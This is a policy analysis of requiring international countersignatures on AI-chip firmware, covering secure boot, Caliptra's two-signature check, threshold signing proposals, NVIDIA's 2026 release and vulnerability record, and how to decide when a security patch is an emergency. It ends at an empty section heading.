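# Emergency security patches for AI chips that need an international countersignature

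## How AI chips accept new firmware, and what a second signature would change

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, run their lowest-level code (firmware) only if it has a valid digital signature. Today that signature comes from the vendor, the company that designed the chip. Some proposals for international AI governance would also require a countersignature from an oversight body acting for several governments, so that no single company or state could change what the chip permits. The oversight body would countersign each release (one signed version of the firmware) after the vendor had signed it. This requirement would apply to security fixes too.

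Suppose attackers have found a flaw in the chips' firmware and are using it to break into data centres. The vendor has a tested fix six days after the first attack, but the chips will not run it until several governments have signed it, and their ordinary review takes three weeks. Operators then need four days to install it. The chips are open to attack for 31 days, compared with 10 if the vendor's signature had been enough. These figures are all assumed, because no such scheme operates today.

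The 31 days are that chip's exposure window, the time from when attackers can exploit a flaw until a given chip runs the fix. Review adds little to the window if the approvers (the states, blocs or institutions whose keys together make the countersignature) finish while the flaw is still a well-kept secret. Once attackers can exploit the flaw, each day of review is a day of exposure. Each chip has its own window, so two data centres that receive the same release on the same morning can close their windows weeks apart.

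### Firmware, drivers and secure boot

Firmware is the code that runs on a chip and the controllers around it, below the software an operator would normally install. An accelerator server contains a lot of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU, the processor that does the AI arithmetic, also contains 10 to 40 small cores for jobs such as chip management and security. Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host computer and has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The GPU's memory holds the weights of whatever model is running, so a serious enough flaw in the System Processor's firmware could expose the model.

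The network card and the baseboard management controller also have firmware. Modern network cards encrypt traffic between servers and can read the accelerator's memory directly. The baseboard management controller is a small computer that supervises the server and has access to readings such as power use. These parts need not come from the GPU's vendor. Amazon, for instance, fits its own network cards to Nvidia's rack-scale systems. The GPU vendor's signature therefore covers only some of the firmware in the rack, and a countersignature rule that applied only to that vendor's firmware would leave out the rest.

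Unlike firmware, a driver runs on the host computer, where it passes work and commands to the GPU. Whoever controls the host can modify or replace the driver, and the GPU's signature check does not cover it. A countersignature requirement enforced by the chip would therefore apply only to firmware, and a vendor could in principle release a fix made entirely in the driver without a countersignature.

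Secure boot restricts a chip to firmware that its vendor has signed. The vendor signs releases with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, where no update can alter it. *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, a document from the open-source security chip project OpenTitan, divides the check into four steps. The boot code gets the public key, computes a digest of the firmware (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes), runs the signature through the verification algorithm, and checks the result. According to the copy of OpenTitan's documentation that Google hosts, this first code sits in read-only memory and does very little besides authenticate the next stage and jump to it. Later stages can check their successors in the same way, so trust in the whole stack depends on a few kilobytes of code that nobody can rewrite.

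A valid signature shows who made a release but not whether it is current, so an old version with a known security flaw keeps its valid signature forever. Many chips therefore add anti-rollback, a hardware counter that stops them from returning to a release older than a set version.

Secure boot can also be attacked physically. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that an unprotected device accepts a signature it should reject. A second signature would help little against this attack if the same circuit checks both.

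### Who signs today

Only the vendor signs firmware, which makes approving an emergency patch simple. Once the vendor is satisfied with a fix, it signs and publishes it, and no outside party can delay the release. But the vendor can also release code that nobody outside has reviewed, which is why other governments might want their own signing key.

The chip-security bills before the US Congress would not change this arrangement. The relevant one, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025 to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That text would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, to verify whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware,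 hardware or physical, and periodic on-site audits would count. The toughest option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), is a signal by which the GPU reports its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could of course do it, but never put that in writing.

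As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. If it passes, it will probably be as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to that bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the wider package (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, held out longest, and first signalled support on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the final approval needed to attach three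 export-control bills, and that the text was due within days. Newsroom America had listed the Chip Security Act among the three bills under consideration in November, so it is probably in the package, but this can't be confirmed until the text is published.

Whatever their final wording, these are national measures. The US Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and none of the options under discussion gives a foreign government or an international body a signing key. If Commerce chose a location check built into firmware and the check had a flaw, the vendor would presumably sign the fix alone, as it does now for other flaws.

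### A design that already checks two signatures

Two-signature checking does exist in published hardware designs. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the small block inside a larger chip that checks firmware before the rest of the chip depends on it. Microsoft established it with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, now at revision 2.1 though still with some unfinished passages, requires a signature from the vendor and another from the "owner", meaning whoever owns the machine, typically a cloud company. When a release arrives, the boot code works through twelve steps, which come down to these:

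1. It computes a fingerprint of the vendor key list that came with the release and compares it with a fingerprint in the chip's fuses, which are memory that can take a value only once. It then confirms that the vendor key in use is on that list.
2. It compares the owner's keys with a second fingerprint in the fuses, if the fuses hold one.
3. It makes sure the fuses do not mark the vendor key as revoked.
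4. It computes digests of the release's header and checks the vendor's signature, then the owner's. If either fails, it rejects the release.
5. It compares the table of contents with a digest in the signed header, and each piece of firmware with a digest in the table.
6. It compares the release's security version number with the anti-rollback counter, and rejects a lower number however good the signatures are.

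Both parties sign only the header, but the chain of digests ties it to every byte of the firmware. If the vendor corrects a single line, the digests change and both old signatures become invalid. The chip checks an emergency security fix, however small, in the same way as a complete rewrite.

The two parties could sign in either order or at the same time, because both signatures sit outside the signed header and neither covers the other. A rule that the oversight body signs second is procedural and not required by the cryptography, so the oversight body could start work before the vendor has finished.

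Caliptra can update its main firmware without a reboot, and it repeats the full check on the new firmware when it does. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* boot-code specification provides that if such an update fails the check, the chip keeps running the firmware it already has. If a fix lacked its countersignature, a governed chip built this way would therefore keep running the flawed release.

Caliptra is a weaker precedent than it first looks, for three reasons. First, the owner usually has its own data at risk, so it has a stronger incentive than a foreign ministry to sign a fix quickly. Second, the specification fixes the owner's key only if someone has written its fingerprint into the chip's fuses. Otherwise, the boot code takes the owner's key from the release itself, so whoever assembles the release can choose the key. Caliptra reports the key's fingerprint in its attestation (a cryptographic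 statement by the chip of what it is running), so an inspector could notice a wrong key, but only after the fact. An oversight body would therefore want its key's fingerprint in the fuses before the chip reached a customer. Third, the two-signature rule applies only to Caliptra's own firmware. The surrounding chip's firmware goes through other authorisation steps, and a treaty would have to extend the rule to them explicitly.

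### From one second signer to a group of states

In Caliptra the second signer is a single party. The closest proposals to an international countersignature are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), described in three linked reports in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, an open-source processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor could certify facts about the chip's work without revealing the details, for example that training a given model took less than some amount of computation. It could also enforce rules by blocking the chip. The rules are in the guarantee processor's firmware, so whoever can sign that firmware sets the rules. Petrie and colleagues allow the signer to be anyone from the chip's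 owner to a quorum of states.

Petrie and Aarne propose letting several parties decide together through a k-of-n threshold, where firmware counts as approved once any k of n authorised parties have signed it. They want to prevent any single actor from imposing excessive restrictions on everyone else. Their short pseudocode for the check takes the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k.

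The processor computes a digest of the file and works down the list of signatures. It skips an entry if the signer's name is not in the table or if it has already counted that signer. Otherwise, it checks the signature against the digest with the signer's public key and, if the signature is valid, adds the signer to the count. The processor accepts the firmware as soon as the count reaches k and rejects it if the list runs out first.

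This example assumes five approvers and a threshold of three. A release arrives with two signatures from A and one each from B, C and a state that is not an approver. The processor counts A only once and ignores the state that is not an approver, so the total is three and it accepts the release.

This is a sketch, and Petrie and Aarne say that the logic can carry more complex rules. The sketch gives the vendor no special role, so a chip that needed approval from both the vendor and the oversight body would have to run an ordinary vendor check as well and accept the release only when both checks passed. It also has no clock and no field for urgency. Nor does it distinguish a refusal from an absence, because an approver that has found a backdoor in a fix sends nothing, and neither does one whose signing officer is on holiday. For a routine change, correspondence over the following weeks can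 establish the reason, but in an emergency there may be no time for that.

Petrie and Aarne add that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. In their examples, an update to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority might be enough to change a parameter file within an agreed range. An update could also change the rules for accepting later updates, including who the approvers are, so approvers have good reason to read even routine-looking releases carefully.

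The third report, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), is stricter. In its basic configuration, every approver must sign every update, so k equals n. The approvers would be a small set of major states or groups of states, whose public keys would be set in the guarantee processor during assembly. Each release would also expire after a set period, such as three months, unless some fraction of the approvers extended it. Aarne and Petrie discuss k-of-n voting as the main alternative, but they expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block anything they dislike. If they are right, a scheme that began with a threshold well below n could move back towards giving each major state a veto.

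The argument for unanimity concerns changes to rules. If any approver can refuse, the rules change only when there is real consensus about a risk, and no faction can use the chips against a rival. Aarne and Petrie accept the drawback that agreement takes longer with more approvers. That delay may well be acceptable for a new restriction on AI training, but when a patch fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, it gives them more time to exploit it.

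How often emergency patches would conflict with the countersignature requirement depends partly on where the guarantee logic runs. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it on the network card, in a design that does not require trusting the accelerator's internals. The states' signatures could then cover a fairly small amount of code, and the GPU's firmware might still need only its vendor's signature. Petrie and Aarne also consider using a firmware update to run the logic on processors already inside existing accelerators, which would be cheaper and faster. The countersignature would then cover the vendor's own firmware, where many ordinary bugs occur.

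None of the three reports explains in detail how an urgent patch would get the signatures it needs. They discuss patching only briefly, and mostly in terms of making operators install what the approvers have already signed. Petrie and colleagues suggest compulsory updates, perhaps every three months, to keep device security current. Aarne and Petrie suggest shorter lifetimes for the first firmware versions, perhaps one month, so that bugs can be patched quickly. Neither measure would get a fix signed sooner. Petrie and Aarne also warn that if no later update could revoke a fallback version, any security flaw in that version could be fixed only with the users' cooperation.

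Exempting patches from the countersignature would let the vendor change the rules without one. The chip checks only a digest and some signatures, so it could not tell whether a release labelled a patch really was one. The variable thresholds are closer to an emergency procedure, but their only example of a lighter requirement is for changing a parameter within agreed bounds. Most security fixes change code, so they would probably fall under the heavier threshold for whole-system updates.

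## Which releases need the second signature, and how many there are

The amount of countersigning work depends on how often the vendor ships code and how much of that code the treaty covers. NVIDIA publishes its release schedule, release notes and security bulletins, so its 2026 record gives a fair idea of an oversight body's workload.

Driver releases should be counted, even though the chip does not check the driver. NVIDIA includes the GPU System Processor's firmware in the driver download, and the driver works only with firmware from the same release. A new driver therefore normally comes with a new firmware file, which would need new signatures. To ship a driver-only fix without a countersignature, NVIDIA would have to change its packaging so that one firmware file worked with several drivers.

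### NVIDIA's driver branches

NVIDIA maintains several lines of its driver at once, called branches, with numbers such as R580 and R595. NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes three types for data-centre GPUs. New feature branches come out about every quarter, for users who want to try new functions early. Production branches, for live data centres, come out about twice a year and get quarterly bug-fix and security releases for one year. A long-term support branch is a production branch that NVIDIA maintains for three years.

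NVIDIA shipped at least 26 releases for Linux, the operating system most AI servers run, between January and November 2026, not counting test versions and the matching Windows releases. An oversight body working from the schedule above might expect only 12 to 16 a year, with two or three production branches supported at once.

| Branch | Type | Linux releases in 2026 | Known dates |
|---|---|---|---|
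| R535 | Long-term support (ended June) | 2 | Jan 13, Apr 28 |
| R570 | Production (ended January) | 1 | Jan 13 |
| R580 | Long-term support | 9 | Feb 9, Feb 25, Mar 15, Apr 28, Jun 15, Oct 21 |
| R595 | Production | 7 | Mar 24, Apr 28, May 29, Aug 3, Oct 22 |
| R610 | New feature | 2 | May 27, Aug 3 |
| R615 | New feature | 3 | Oct 19 |
| R620 | Long-term support | 2 | Nov 4 |

The dates come from NVIDIA's release notes, endoflife.date (a site that tracks software support periods), and news items such as PenguinPulse's *NVIDIA Releases Linux Display Driver 595.80 as Current Stable Update* (2026). Eight of the 26 releases have no date in the table, but their version numbers place them in 2026. Six of these appear on NVIDIA's developer forum, one in OSS Malta's *NVIDIA 595.84 Linux Driver Released with Fixes for Many Games*, and one in Linux From Scratch's *nvidia r580 intro*. The true total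 is probably higher.

R595 had seven releases in the seven months to October 22, about one every five weeks. Some were mainly for gamers, and the data-centre release notes for March 24, April 28 and August 3 are closer to the quarterly schedule. Gaming releases don't explain R580's pace as well, because its data-centre notes went from version 5.0 on January 8 to version 10.0 on June 15, roughly one edition a month. An oversight body could ignore the gaming releases only if data-centre chips could not run them.

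NVIDIA often ships on several branches at once, as it did on April 28 with R535, R580 and R595. Reviewers could study a shared fix once, but each of the three firmware files would need its own countersignature.

### Firmware for the rest of the server

NVIDIA ships the other firmware in a server separately, but for its own eight-GPU servers, the DGX H100 and H200, it bundles everything into one package. Package numbers appear to stand for the year and month. The packages for the H100, H200 and newer B200 servers are numbered 25.06.4, 25.10.1, 25.12.2, 26.03.2 and 26.07.2, so NVIDIA releases a new one about every three months.

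NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists about two dozen components, including the baseboard management controller, power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, a Broadcom switch, Intel network adapters, and storage drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. The treaty might not bind any of these suppliers, and some may be unwilling to show their code to foreign governments.

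The July package contained no fixes for the GPU tray, the part of the server that holds the accelerators. The GPU tray's firmware file still has October 2025 in its name, while the motherboard files date from June 2026. So the firmware in the GPU tray package seems to have stayed the same for about nine months, while the firmware that comes with the driver changed roughly every month.

The July package shows why short release notes can mislead. Alongside a fix for a memory leak, NVIDIA added a newer Microsoft key to the server's Secure Boot keys. Whoever holds that type of key can change the list of software the host trusts when it starts. The change was routine maintenance, but a reviewer checking who controls the server would want to know about it and would miss it by looking only at security fixes.

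Security bulletins about controller firmware are less common than those about drivers. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) records one from September 2025 for the management controllers in DGX and HGX servers. VPN Central's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in a microcontroller on its B300 systems that could let an attacker tamper with data.

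### More flaws in each bulletin

Counting releases understates the growth in work, because each security release now fixes more flaws. NVIDIA's GPU driver bulletin of October 2025 covered 6 flaws, according to a third-party index, *Security Bulletin* (2025). The May 2026 bulletin covered 15 according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026), or 14 according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The bulletin of September 30, 2026 covered 114.

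Of those 114 flaws, 98 were in the driver package. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 63 of these were rated high severity and 35 medium. Some of the 98 were in firmware, so a countersignature rule would have applied to their fixes. The other 16 flaws were in vGPU, the software that shares one GPU among several virtual machines. The most serious, scored 9.9 out of 10, was in vGPU's Linux manager, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

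Suppose that checking one fix takes four hours and that the oversight body has five full-time reviewers. They would need a day and a half to check the fixes for the 15 flaws in May. The 114 in September would take them more than eleven working days, not counting the time to review other changes in the same releases.

There is little direct evidence that AI-assisted discovery, the obvious explanation, produced the September batch. On its acknowledgements page, NVIDIA credits a Tencent team and its automated discovery engine, Atuin, with one flaw numbered in 2025, so automated tools can evidently find flaws in NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA may also have saved up fixes and published them together.

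The tracking site stack.watch counted 418 flaws in NVIDIA products in 2026 by late November, against 174 in all of 2025 and 34 in 2024. But the ten latest bulletins on its list were all for host software, mostly tools for building and running AI models, which a chip's signature check would not cover. The company total therefore does not show how many releases would need a second signature, and an oversight body's workload would probably grow more slowly than that total.

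Vendors other than NVIDIA are also publishing very large batches of fixes. In the second half of 2026, Security NEXT ran headlines about 327 fixes in one version of Google's Chrome browser, 655 patches from Oracle and nearly 800 flaws in a Dell network operating system. Without earlier figures for the same products, we can't tell whether their batches have grown.

It is also unclear whether large vendors have moved to faster patch cycles. *Adobe and Nvidia Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reported several advisories from each company in late August, but one busy week doesn't show that either company changed its schedule. NVIDIA did publish bulletins on six of the seven Tuesdays from October 13 to November 24, but those were also mostly for host software.

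### The gap between the fix and the bulletin

Most of these flaws are not emergencies. In May 2026 the site vuln.today listed 160 NVIDIA flaws from the preceding year, and none of them was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The site compiles its list by machine, and attacks can go unnoticed, but these figures suggest that reviewers would spend most of their time on flaws nobody was exploiting.

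There may already be some time for such flaws, because NVIDIA often ships a fixed driver days or weeks before it publishes the bulletin describing them.

| Bulletin | Fixed release | Release shipped | Bulletin published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 580.95.05 (Linux) | Oct 1 | Oct 8 | 7 days |
| May 2026 | 596.36 (Windows) | Apr 28 | by May 18 | at most 20 days |
| September 2026 | 610.88 (Windows) | Aug 3 | Sep 30 | 58 days |
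| September 2026 | 582.78 (Windows) | Sep 30 | Sep 30 | none |

For October 2025, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists the fixed versions, and the vulnerability database GCVE dates the bulletin. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* gives the May release date. Cybersecurity Help's entry for that bulletin is dated May 19, but OSG (2026), a research-computing network, had already sent its members a warning numbered May 18. NVIDIA shipped the matching Linux driver for data-centre GPUs on April 28 as well. The 58-day gap is the least certain because it combines HardverFokusz.hu's list of fixed versions with endoflife.date's release date, and an error in either would change it.

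An oversight body could not currently use these gaps to review releases, because each gap begins when the fixed driver is already public, and the countersignature has to come before that. To make that possible, NVIDIA would have to submit the driver for review on the day it now ships the driver. The approvers would review it in secret, and NVIDIA would publish the driver and the bulletin together, when it now publishes the bulletin.

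The three-week ordinary review assumed earlier would have lasted a day longer than the May gap and two weeks longer than the October 2025 gap, but it would have fitted into the 58-day gap with five weeks to spare. Users of 582.78 would have waited the full three weeks, because NVIDIA shipped that fix and described the flaws on the same day.

Even with a review that fits, operators who install a fixed driver promptly would lose the protection they now have before the bulletin appears. But attackers would also lose the chance to compare the new driver with the old one and work out the flaw while other operators were still unpatched. This seems a reasonable exchange if only the vendor and the finder know about the flaw, but a worse one if somebody else is likely to find it soon.

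Large batches make that more likely. If each flaw independently has a 0.5% chance of becoming known to attackers during a three-week review, the chance that at least one of 15 flaws gets out is 1 − 0.995^15, or about 7%. With 114 flaws, it is about 44%. The 0.5% is an assumption, but at any rate of roughly that size, the routine review of a batch as large as September's could quite easily become an emergency partway through.

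### What the countersignature should cover

The simplest rule is that every component runs only countersigned firmware. Nobody then has to classify a release, and the vendor gains nothing by describing a change as minor. The rule also covers attacks through neighbouring parts, such as a compromised network card leaking a model's weights.

If every release needed a countersignature, approvers would have to review firmware for power supplies and storage drives, often without the source code, and would have less time for the GPU's. Reviewers with too much to read tend to approve things unread, and the countersignature would then delay fixes without protecting anyone.

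A narrower rule would cover only code that can affect the governed functions, meaning whatever the treaty measures or restricts, such as the amount of computation in a training run. The approvers have a legitimate interest in those functions but no obvious reason to approve a change to a cooling fan. The rule would also leave a program short enough for a small expert team to read properly. It would keep most commercial releases out of international politics, which should make vendors and their home governments more willing to join.

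Whether this rule covers a release depends on what the code *can* do, regardless of its release notes. The hardware therefore has to prevent uncovered firmware from reaching the governed part. Petrie and Aarne's network-card design comes close to this. On today's GPUs, the rule would always cover the System Processor's firmware because that processor has wide access.

Release notes would be a poor basis for deciding which releases need the second signature. NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026) lists 17 fixes and does not separate host code from firmware. One fix changes how a register on the B200 clears interrupts from NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Another corrects time measurements in a mode that protects confidential data. Competent reviewers could disagree about whether either fix needs the second signature. A treaty that limited how many GPUs could work together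 might cover the NVLink fix, and one that relied on timing a workload might cover the time measurement fix.

There is a serious argument that security fixes should need no countersignature at all. A serious flaw in the System Processor threatens the treaty as well as the data centre, because an attacker who controls that processor might be able to switch off the function the approvers want to protect. Delaying the fix therefore works against the approvers' own interest. A true security fix also restores behaviour they have already approved, so there is nothing to negotiate. Under time pressure, they would probably rely heavily on the vendor's account of the flaw anyway, so waiting days for their signature might add little assurance.

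Supporters can also point out that vendors already know how to ship security fixes separately from other updates. GeForce driver 582.78, for older Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs, contains security fixes and no game or performance updates, according to Windows Forum's *NVIDIA GeForce 582.78 Security Driver* (2026). TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA plans such updates through 2028.

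But those GPUs no longer get regular feature updates, so NVIDIA only ships fixes for them. On active branches, it mixes security fixes with other changes. For example, the R580 release of April 28 fixed flaws from the May bulletin, but its notes also list a repair for a black screen after resuming and a new way to report memory-row repairs. To use the exemption cleanly, NVIDIA would have to build a separate security-only version for each active branch.

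The more serious objection is that the chip cannot distinguish a security fix from any other release. If security fixes were permanently exempt, only a legal promise would stop the vendor from issuing other releases without the countersignature, and the oversight body could detect a breach only afterwards. A government that joined because it distrusted the vendor, or the vendor's home state, would lose most of what it had bargained for.

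The narrow rule is the best of these options where the hardware can enforce its boundary. On NVIDIA's current GPUs, the closest enforceable rule is to countersign all System Processor firmware, including security fixes. The argument for exempting security fixes is that countersigning delays them, which is a good reason to make countersigning faster instead.

### A year of reviews under each rule

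NVIDIA's 2026 record gives rough numbers for these choices. Two inputs are measured: the 26 Linux driver releases, and two firmware packages for the DGX H100 and H200 (26.03.2 and 26.07.2). The rest are assumed:

- December adds no releases.
- Every driver release contains new System Processor firmware.
- Ten of the 26 driver releases include a security fix, and neither DGX package does.
- A separate guarantee processor would get four releases a year, in line with the three-monthly updates that Petrie and colleagues suggest.

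| Rule | Reviews a year |
|---|---|
| Countersign everything | 28 |
| Only code able to affect governed functions, on today's GPUs | 26 |
| Only code able to affect governed functions, with a separate guarantee processor | 4 |
| Exempt any release that includes a security fix | 18 |
| Exempt only releases that contain nothing but security fixes | 28 |

The hardware design affects the number of reviews far more than the wording of the rule does. The narrow rule saves only two reviews a year on today's GPUs, but 24 with a separate guarantee processor. Exempting security fixes saves ten if mixed releases qualify, but those ten releases would include unreviewed changes. If only pure security releases qualify, the exemption saves none, because the ordinary releases still need review.

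These figures cover one vendor, one operating system and one server model. AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's other servers would add to them.

If each review takes three weeks, 28 reviews take 84 weeks, so on average between one and two would be open at any time. The releases would not arrive evenly. NVIDIA shipped R580 releases on February 9, February 25 and March 15, and the approvers would still have been reviewing each of the first two when the next arrived.

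That overlap matters in an emergency because a vendor normally builds a fix on its latest code. If the approvers had not finished reviewing that code, they would have to review all its other changes along with the fix. The vendor could avoid this by also building the fix on the last countersigned release, but it would need to keep that older release ready for patching and testing at all times.

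## Deciding whether a flaw is an emergency

Declaring an emergency would move one fix to the front of the queue and start a faster review. It would not change what any chip accepts, so a wrong declaration would mostly waste reviewers' time. The test for an emergency can therefore be fairly loose, but it should still exclude most flaws, because urgent fixes can only be reviewed sooner if most others wait.

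The obvious triggers are evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, a working exploit that anyone can download, and a high severity score.

### Confirmed exploitation

The best-known record of exploited flaws is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since 2021. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw: it has a number in the public CVE register, there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, and users have a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. An attack on a honeypot (a decoy machine) counts as exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable machines or a researcher's demonstration code does not.

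A listing affects how quickly US civilian agencies must patch. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued in June, the deadline depends on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. The worst combination gives agencies three days, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Other flaws get 14 days, 60 days or until the next scheduled upgrade, as VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports. Ferris (2026), in *CISA*, describes two flaws that CISA listed on October 23 with a deadline of October 26. If a governed chip had such a flaw, a three-week countersignature review would block the fix until 18 days after the deadline.

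Exploitation is the strongest of the triggers because it shows that delay is already doing harm. But CISA's catalogue would be a poor sole trigger for a treaty because it belongs to one government, and a rival state might not let a US agency decide when that state's reviewers must hurry. Waiting for every approver's national list to agree would be slow. *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a comparison by Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, covers five such lists as of September 18, 2026. For the 2,630 flaws on more than one list, the median time between the first listing and the last was 16 days. The lists also differ greatly in size, with 1,715 entries on CISA's and 50 on the EU cybersecurity agency's.

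CISA's other two conditions, a CVE number and a remedy, are also a problem because attackers may exploit a flaw before it has either. The oversight body would want to start work then. A better rule would accept either a listing in any one recognised catalogue or first-hand evidence, such as logs or a memory image from an attacked machine.

### Public exploits and severity scores

Published exploit code gives earlier warning than a confirmed attack, because attackers can use the code before anyone detects them. But exploit code often works only on particular chip models or settings, so the oversight body should keep a few of each governed chip model and test the exploit on them. Testing might take hours if the code is complete.

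Severity scores are available earliest, often on the day a vendor publishes a flaw. The usual one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 counted as high. Its base score combines how hard an attack is with how much damage it could do, but doesn't account for whether anyone is attacking.

CISA also uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that produces an instruction instead of a number. Its questions cover the state of exploitation, whether an attack can be automated, its technical impact, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. The four possible answers are:

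- **Track:** fix the flaw on the normal schedule.
- **Track\*:** keep to the normal schedule but watch for changes.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and fix it sooner than normal.
- **Act:** involve the leadership and fix it as soon as possible.

The two systems can disagree about the same flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23281* (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver for Windows that an attacker with an ordinary local account could use to run code, by winning a race between two operations. Version 3.1 of CVSS gives these weights:

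- Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.55 (local access) × 0.44 (hard to time) × 0.62 (ordinary account) × 0.85 (no action by a victim) = 1.05
- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

The sum is 6.92, which CVSS rounds up to 7.0, so the flaw is just inside the high band. The calculation uses the standard's weights. It assumes the worst impact on secrecy, integrity and availability, and that the damage stays within the driver's security boundary.

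CISA's SSVC entry for the same flaw records no exploitation, no automation and total impact. Under CISA's decision tree, those values lead to Track, or to Track\* where the stakes are highest. An emergency rule based on a CVSS score of 7 or more would have pulled reviewers off other work for a flaw that CISA would leave on the normal schedule.

Firmware shows a similar mismatch between severity and likelihood of exploitation. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists NVIDIA's March 2025 bulletin for the management controller on its eight-GPU Hopper boards with a CVSS severity score of 8.1 and a 0.00022 probability of exploitation within 30 days, or about 1 in 4,500. That probability comes from a statistical model called EPSS, and it could be too low because the model has few attacks on data-centre GPUs to train on.

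A severity score can also understate the danger of a flaw. In April 2023 CISA listed a flaw in the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. According to thrunt's *Arm Mali GPU Kernel Driver Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, it exposed only information about the operating system's kernel. Such a leak usually scores well below a flaw that allows code execution, but attackers can combine it with other flaws to take over a device.

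Relying on scores would also trigger the emergency process far too often. NVIDIA's September 2026 driver batch alone contained 63 high-severity flaws. The oversight body could still use CVSS to decide which reports to read first, and SSVC's questions to decide whether to hurry.

For an AI chip, the question about exposure should be whether anyone outside the operator's trusted staff can run code on it. A GPU deep inside a cluster is not "publicly exposed" in the directive's sense, but a cloud customer who rents time on it can run code there.

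### How quickly attackers move

Attackers now often exploit a flaw before there is a patch. Google's threat intelligence group measured an average of 63 days from patch to exploitation in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average was −1 day, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at an estimated −7 days for 2025, so exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. This is close to the opening example, which assumed that attackers were six days ahead of the tested fix.

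Mandiant (2026), Google's incident response business, bases the report's metrics on its own investigations of targeted attacks between January 1 and December 31, 2025. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they used in secret for months could lower it a lot. It doesn't mean that a typical flaw comes under attack a week before its patch.

Most disclosed flaws are never exploited. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the share that attackers exploited in 2025 at 0.8%, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The figure is this low even though Rapid7 sells security products and has some interest in alarming figures.

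Rapid7 (2026) measured the time from an exploited flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalogue. In a year, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 to 28.5. CIRCL's median for the same catalogue is 251 days because it counts every entry, including old flaws that CISA added when it set the catalogue up. Rapid7's figure is therefore the better guide to new flaws. Exploitation began earlier than the listing dates it uses.

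Publishing a fix can also attract new attackers. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited after it. A flaw that only one careful group is using can therefore become much more dangerous on the day the fix is released, so operators need to have the fix by then.

Attacks on a published flaw are confirmed after a median of five days, so a three-week ordinary review would often still be running by then. The oversight body should therefore check every day for signs that a flaw under review is being exploited, and be able to upgrade the review to an emergency without a new application.

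### What has happened to GPUs so far

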